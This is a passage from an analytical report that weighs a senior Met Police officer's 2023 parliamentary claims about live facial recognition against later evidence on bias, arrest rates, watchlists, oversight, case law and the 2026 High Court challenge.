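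Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The NPCC told forces to use a higher threshold, then went back to the old one after forces complained. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, found out only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing that we had not previously been told", given the office's regular meetings with the Home Office and the police. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, quoted by DIGIT, said there was no evidence that the bias had harmed anyone in any particular case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

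Chiswick does not appear to have responded in public, although she was the NPCC's lead for facial recognition. Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable who leads on the database, replied for the NPCC. She said that the decision to restore the old threshold "was not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public, according to DESIblitz. Chiswick may not have responded because the database had its own lead. It is not publicly known whether Chiswick had any part in the decision.

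This finding does not contradict her claim about running LFR without bias, which concerned the NEC software. But it does change how one part of the 2023 Commons hearing reads. Mansfield told MPs that retrospective searches had been 100% accurate in his test and so showed no bias, but he was referring to the NEC software. Chiswick had said earlier that the Met made its retrospective searches through the national database, which used Cognitec. An MP could easily have thought the perfect score applied to the searches the Met was actually making.

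### From a handful of arrests to more than 2,100

Karen Yeung questioned whether eight arrests in 2022 could justify scanning 144,000 faces. She said that none of the eight was for a serious crime and that many were for shoplifting or minor drug offences. She regarded each scan as, on the face of it, a breach of privacy. She also asked how the Met could have justified including each of the 9,700 images on its Oxford Circus watchlist.

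Chiswick also stressed how little the scan affects passers-by, calling it "fleeting and instantaneous". She said that London has many wanted people and that surveys put public support for police use of the technology at between 60% and 80%. She accepted that the Oxford Street list would have included prolific shoplifters, but said that it also covered murderers and rapists. She and Yeung differed mainly over how much a scan matters to the person scanned. Even a few arrests could justify a day's work if the scan hardly affects that person, but 18,000 scans for each arrest is very hard to justify if it is a real intrusion.

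That return has improved greatly. The Met made 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, or about one for every 3,100 faces scanned. More than half of the people arrested were wanted by the courts, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. Longer watchlists probably helped, and better-chosen locations may have too.

By July 2025 the Met was citing 1,035 arrests since January 2024. Its reported total passed 1,400 that October and 2,100 by April 2026. These totals don't flatly contradict Chiswick's 2023 statement that LFR was "not a tool for mass arrests", since the system still flags almost none of the people who walk past.

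A correct alert can also lead to something other than an arrest. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch told the BBC that most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. Some were on the list so that officers could check whether they were obeying a court order. Such checks may well be useful, but they are different from finding a fugitive. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, for example, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions.

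### What a baseline would need

Chiswick has said more than once that the police would not have caught these people without LFR. She told MPs that they "would still be at large", and she told the Lords that officers could not otherwise have found the seven people they arrested in Croydon. The Met's 2025 announcement said only that those arrested "may" have stayed at large. Some cases support her, such as that of a person arrested at the 2025 Carnival who had been wanted for nearly ten years. But police find wanted people in other ways every day, and some of those caught with LFR would have turned up within weeks.

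Graham Stringer asked Chiswick about a baseline. She told him that the Met was looking at other ways to evaluate the benefits and that recent arrests took time to pass through the courts. By October 2025, more than 1,000 of the first 1,400 or so arrests had led to a charge or caution. This shows that most of the arrests were well founded, but it does not show what would have happened without the cameras.

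A proper comparison would need places or people that LFR did not reach. The Met already scores every part of London for crime, so it could choose similar hotspots, assign the cameras to some of them at random, and send the same number of officers to the rest for ordinary policing. It could then compare arrests per officer-hour, the seriousness of the offences, convictions and later crime, including crime in neighbouring streets. It could also measure how long people on the watchlist stayed at large compared with similar wanted people not on it.

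The figures from the fixed-camera pilot in Croydon fall well short of this. UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* reports that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same six months a year earlier, and the IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six month facial recognition trial* reports that the Met credited LFR with the fall. Without a similar area for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the fall would have happened anyway. The Met's own numbers give some reason to doubt its explanation, since 173 arrests at one every 35 minutes come to only about 100 hours of deployment, or roughly four hours a week.

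## Chiswick's position on law, watchlists and oversight

Chiswick argues that the police already have the power to use LFR, and that existing laws and guidance control it well enough. The High Court upheld the Met's current policy in April 2026, which supports her argument. But the judges did not rule on the older policy she defended in 2023, and some of what she told Parliament that year no longer describes what the Met does.

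### The common-law argument

Chiswick made much the same legal argument to both parliamentary committees. Police powers under the common law, which judges have developed without an Act of Parliament, cover LFR. The Human Rights Act, the Equality Act and the Data Protection Act limit how the police use it. The courts accepted this basis in *Bridges*, Cardiff resident Ed Bridges's case against South Wales Police. The College of Policing's guidance adds detail.

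The common-law power has good support. As Holgate and Farbey summarise it, the High Court judges who first heard *Bridges* in 2019 reasoned that the police's duty to prevent and detect crime allows them to make reasonable use of photographs, even of people they don't suspect. On this reasoning, the police need a statute for physically intrusive methods, such as taking fingerprints or entering a home, but not for LFR, which involves no physical contact.

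Chiswick overstated the rulings when she told the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee that the original judgment and the appeal both "found that common law was sufficient". By the 2020 appeal, the two sides agreed that the force had the power, so the Court of Appeal said it did not need to address the question. The claimants in the 2026 case also accepted that the police had the power. The common-law premise therefore rests on one High Court ruling, which neither later court had to test.

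She also didn't tell the peers that South Wales Police had lost the appeal. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and any interference with it must be "in accordance with the law", which requires published rules clear enough to stop officers acting on a whim. The Court of Appeal found that the force's rules did not settle who could go on a watchlist or where the cameras could go. One watchlist category was "other persons where intelligence is required", and no document gave any criteria for choosing a location. The court considered the Data Protection Act an important but insufficient safeguard. Bridges won on three of his five grounds, according to the UK Government's *Government Response to the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's letter*. One was that the force had not done enough to check its software for bias.

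Chiswick knew about these findings. Seven months earlier she had told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the Met and the College had learned from what the court said about "the who and the where".

The appeal judges agreed with the police on proportionality. They held that being scanned had a negligible effect on Bridges, and that scanning many other people did not give that effect more weight. This reasoning directly counters Karen Yeung's complaint about the 144,000 faces scanned in 2022. Even so, the Met now tells authorising officers in its own policy that a deployment is harder to justify the more people's rights it affects.

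The College of Policing published its guidance in March 2022, and the government says this fixed the problems with who could be put on a watchlist and where the cameras could be used. The Court of Appeal had accepted that such rules can be in police policies and need not be in an Act. But the guidance leaves each force to write its own detailed policy. In June 2024 the Met accepted that parts of its policy were unclear and might make its approach look more permissive than intended, and it published a replacement that September. The policy in force when Chiswick spoke to Parliament was therefore weaker than she made it sound.

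Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and human rights lawyer, objected that the three Acts Chiswick relied on restrict police powers but don't create any. She asked for the "democratic and legal justification" for LFR. Her legal objection is hard to sustain after *Bridges*, but her democratic one is much stronger, because Parliament has never voted on whether the police should scan crowds, or for which crimes. A court can't make up for the lack of a vote, and Holgate and Farbey wrote that they were not responsible for political or social choices.

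### Who goes on a watchlist

Chiswick said that the Met chose people for its watchlists by type of crime and deleted the lists. She told MPs that there was no policing purpose in keeping a list to produce a demographic breakdown, and added that the Met would never put together one that was 90% any one demographic. Dawn Butler replied, "But if you do not measure it, how do you know?"

Butler was right about this. Choosing by type of crime won't produce a balanced list if the police arrest some groups more often for those crimes, and a list of wanted offenders could easily be close to 90% men. Before deleting a list, the Met could count the people on it by sex and ethnicity, where its records show them, and keep only the totals. The Equality Act duty that South Wales Police failed to meet in *Bridges* would probably give it a lawful reason to do so.

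Yeung objected that nobody considers each person on the watchlist individually. Mark Travis of South Wales Police told the Lords that his force selects whole categories of people, and Chiswick said the Met did the same. The Oxford Circus list had 9,700 people on it, too many for an officer to consider one by one. Chiswick answered that the seriousness of a crime depends partly on where it happens, and that prolific shoplifting is serious for a shop on Oxford Street. The government also disputed Yeung's claim that none of the 2022 arrests was for a serious crime, saying that those arrested included people wanted over alleged threats to kill and for extradition on drug and violence offences.

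For many people on such a list, a court or an investigator has already made an individual decision, by issuing a warrant or finding grounds for suspicion. This is a reasonable answer to Yeung as long as the records are up to date, but it works less well for people the police don't want to arrest. Chakrabarti said that only 234 of the 790 people on Northamptonshire Police's list for the Silverstone Formula 1 weekend were wanted for arrest. The courts have asked for less than Yeung does. In *Bridges* they were satisfied with objective categories, such as people suspected of an offence or wanted on a warrant.

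Chiswick also told MPs that there had to be "some likelihood" of the people on a watchlist being in the area. She said she would not put someone from Newcastle on a list for Camden, citing *Bridges*. In fact, Bridges's lawyers had asked for a rule that the police must have good reason to expect the people they seek to be at the location, but neither court thought it necessary.

The Met's current policy is looser than the one she described. When a watchlist is for a crime hotspot, some suspects on it must be linked to the kinds of offence common there. But the Met's barrister accepted that three large groups need no link to the location: serious criminals, people wanted by the courts, and offenders under special public protection arrangements. In the eight months to May 2025, the system identified an average of 0.06% of the people on a watchlist, or roughly nine out of 15,500.

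Holgate and Farbey saw no legal difficulty in this because they thought the extra names do not intrude any further on innocent passers-by. This is not quite right, since their own judgment quotes the National Physical Laboratory's estimate that a list of 10,000 produces ten times as many false alerts as a list of 1,000.

It is also unclear whether the Met makes a new list each time, as Chiswick said it did. The claimants' barrister pointed out that the Met's published records for 2023 and 2024 show lists of exactly the same size at different places. The judges agreed that this was hard to explain as coincidence and that the Met may have used some lists twice, but they made no finding because the claimants had not raised the point properly in their claim. Two deployments on the same day could share a list without breaking the 24-hour rule, but that list would not really be "bespoke" to each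 place.

### Fewer regulators and broader laws

Chiswick said that too many overlapping bodies oversaw LFR, including the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the Equality and Human Rights Commission, and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, whose office a government bill at the time would have abolished. She wanted fewer bodies asking better questions, and thought that reducing the number would probably help. Carol Monaghan, a Scottish National Party MP, objected that the ICO's advice to the police was different from scrutiny. Chiswick said she couldn't answer for the ICO. In December she told the Lords that she wanted "to be overseen by a body with teeth".

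Wanting fewer regulators is consistent with wanting a stronger one, but abolishing an office only reduces their number. The bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The ICO can already fine a police force or issue an enforcement notice, but it depends heavily on what the police tell it, as it found with the bias in the national database search.

Graham Stringer asked Chiswick whether any outside body checked that the system blurs and deletes faces as she had said. She offered to show the system to anyone who wanted to see it, listed the regulators, and pointed to the National Physical Laboratory, which had tested accuracy and bias but not deletion. Baroness Sanderson later suggested public scrutiny panels like those for stop and search, and Chiswick said she "would not rule it out".

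Chiswick was doubtful about passing a law for each new technology, because it would be out of date by the time Parliament passed it. She preferred broader laws and accepted that they would need to change as AI developed. Her objection is sensible when a law would name a particular product or algorithm. It is weaker against legal rules on who may be on a watchlist or who must approve a deployment, since those questions stay much the same when the software improves.

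Chiswick promised to pursue registration under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the basis of the government's register of algorithms. The Lords committee wanted to make registration compulsory and let a central body impose penalties. The government replied only that the Home Office would work with other departments on how to apply the standard to policing.

### Polls and consent

Chiswick often appeals to public support. In May 2023 she told MPs that between 70% and 85% of people supported police use of LFR, a higher range than the one she gave the Lords that December. She acknowledged that the earlier polls were several years old, that the answer depended on the question, and that support was lower in particular communities.

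That last point matters a great deal because the Met says it polices by consent. It chooses places by their crime rate, so some neighbourhoods will see the cameras far more often than others, and a national majority is weak evidence that people there agree. Sanderson made this point about Brixton, where she said stop and search had already scarred the community. Chiswick's answer was better communication, which assumes that people object mainly because they don't understand the technology. Some probably do, but others may understand it well and still distrust the officers using it.

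Individual consent is even weaker. Chiswick told MPs that she had seen many people turn back before reaching the cameras and that this was "absolutely fine". Butler described a person who was fined £90 after covering their face to avoid the cameras.

### The Lords' conclusions and the government's reply

The Lords committee rejected most of Chiswick's legal case in a letter to the home secretary, *Letter dated 26 January 2024 from Baroness Hamwee* (Hamwee, 2024). The committee noted that the police evidence contrasted with the "fundamental deficiencies" the Court of Appeal had found, and said that the ruling in *Bridges* was too specific to that case to be a clear basis for LFR. It wanted an Act of Parliament to govern the technology, with compulsory criteria for watchlists and national training. It also warned that forces might soon link cameras to trawl a population as large as Greater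 London's without regulation, as Rowe reported in *Peer queries live facial technology*.

The government rejected nearly all of this in March 2024. It said the existing legal framework was comprehensive and that *Bridges* applied to every force in England and Wales. It thought the police were best placed to decide who went on their watchlists, and that oversight was already substantial. Its view on legislation was close to Chiswick's, since it favoured Acts based on broad principles that could keep up with the technology.

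Ministers have since moved towards the committee's position. In December 2025, under a Labour government, the Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. But Parliament had not legislated by June 2026, when the Met announced it would put cameras in the West End and Soho. Critics said the police were "rushing ahead" without regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026).

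### The High Court challenge

Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo began their case in May 2024. The system had matched Thompson with his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly seriously injuring Thompson. Officers doubted they had the right man but threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

The original claim was about the policy in force at that time. After the Met replaced that policy, the two sides settled that part of the case and the Met agreed to pay Thompson, so no court has decided whether the 2023 policy was lawful.

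The claimants also argued that the new policy still let officers put cameras in almost any busy place. Martin Utley, their expert, estimated that hotspots and the routes into them covered 85% of London, and later 62% when he counted only roads and paths. Chiswick replied that Utley had ignored private land and the Thames, among other obstacles. The Met's own analysis found that crime hotspots made up 25% of London and that it could physically use LFR in only 7.6%. She also showed that the Met did not simply choose busy places. Cameras detected 97 faces a minute at a hotspot in Shepherd's Bush but fewer than nine at one in Thornton Heath.

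The judges called Chiswick's evidence about crowds "powerful". They refused to admit Utley's reports, because the share of London a policy covers does not determine whether it is lawful. They also refused to admit Chiswick's third statement, and they compared her exchange with Utley to a game of ping pong.

The High Court dismissed the claim against the new live facial recognition (LFR) policy, which Chiswick now defends. The policy sets out why the police may use LFR, whom they may look for and where, and it requires an officer to judge that every deployment is proportionate. The court's *Press Summary* (2026) describes these safeguards as materially different from the rules that failed in *Bridges*.

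Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the ruling is also narrow. The claimants did not argue that LFR was disproportionate or that the Met had breached its equality duty. The judges found the argument about race too weak to accept, but they said that a policy with discriminatory effects could fail the legal test. Starkey (2026) reports in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants planned to appeal.

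### From vans to lampposts and phones

In 2023 Chiswick told MPs that the cameras were on a van and that "that loop is closed". The Croydon pilot changed this by using fixed cameras, which staff watched remotely while officers waited nearby. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people, a slightly higher rate than the Met's overall figure for the year to September 2025.

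Using a van was therefore only the practice at the time. Travis had told the Lords that moving from vehicles to fixed infrastructure would be "a big step" and would need very tight professional guidance. The move is also likely to be harder to reverse if the Met puts cameras across the West End.

Several other assurances from 2023 still hold. The system deletes the biometric data of anyone it doesn't match, which the Court of Appeal regarded as crucial, and the policy requires the Met to delete watchlists within 24 hours. London's ordinary CCTV cameras were still not running LFR when the High Court gave judgment. Chiswick told MPs that linking them to LFR was probably possible, but that the law was an obstacle because the police would have to show it was necessary and proportionate. That legal limit remains untested, because Holgate and Farbey declined to consider either permanent cameras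 or links to CCTV.

Chiswick also told MPs that the Met used only live and retrospective facial recognition, and that photographing people with a phone happened elsewhere in the country. By November 2026 the Met was testing this too. CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, says in its article *Facial recognition* (2026) that about 100 officers could photograph a person without consent and compare the picture with around one million custody photographs. The officers have to explain why they are doing it.

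The phone trial is more targeted than LFR because an officer chooses whose face to check, but it searches a collection about 100 times the size of the watchlists Chiswick described in 2023. It also falls outside the College's LFR guidance, which she relied on and which, as of March 2024, expressly excluded searches from an officer's phone.
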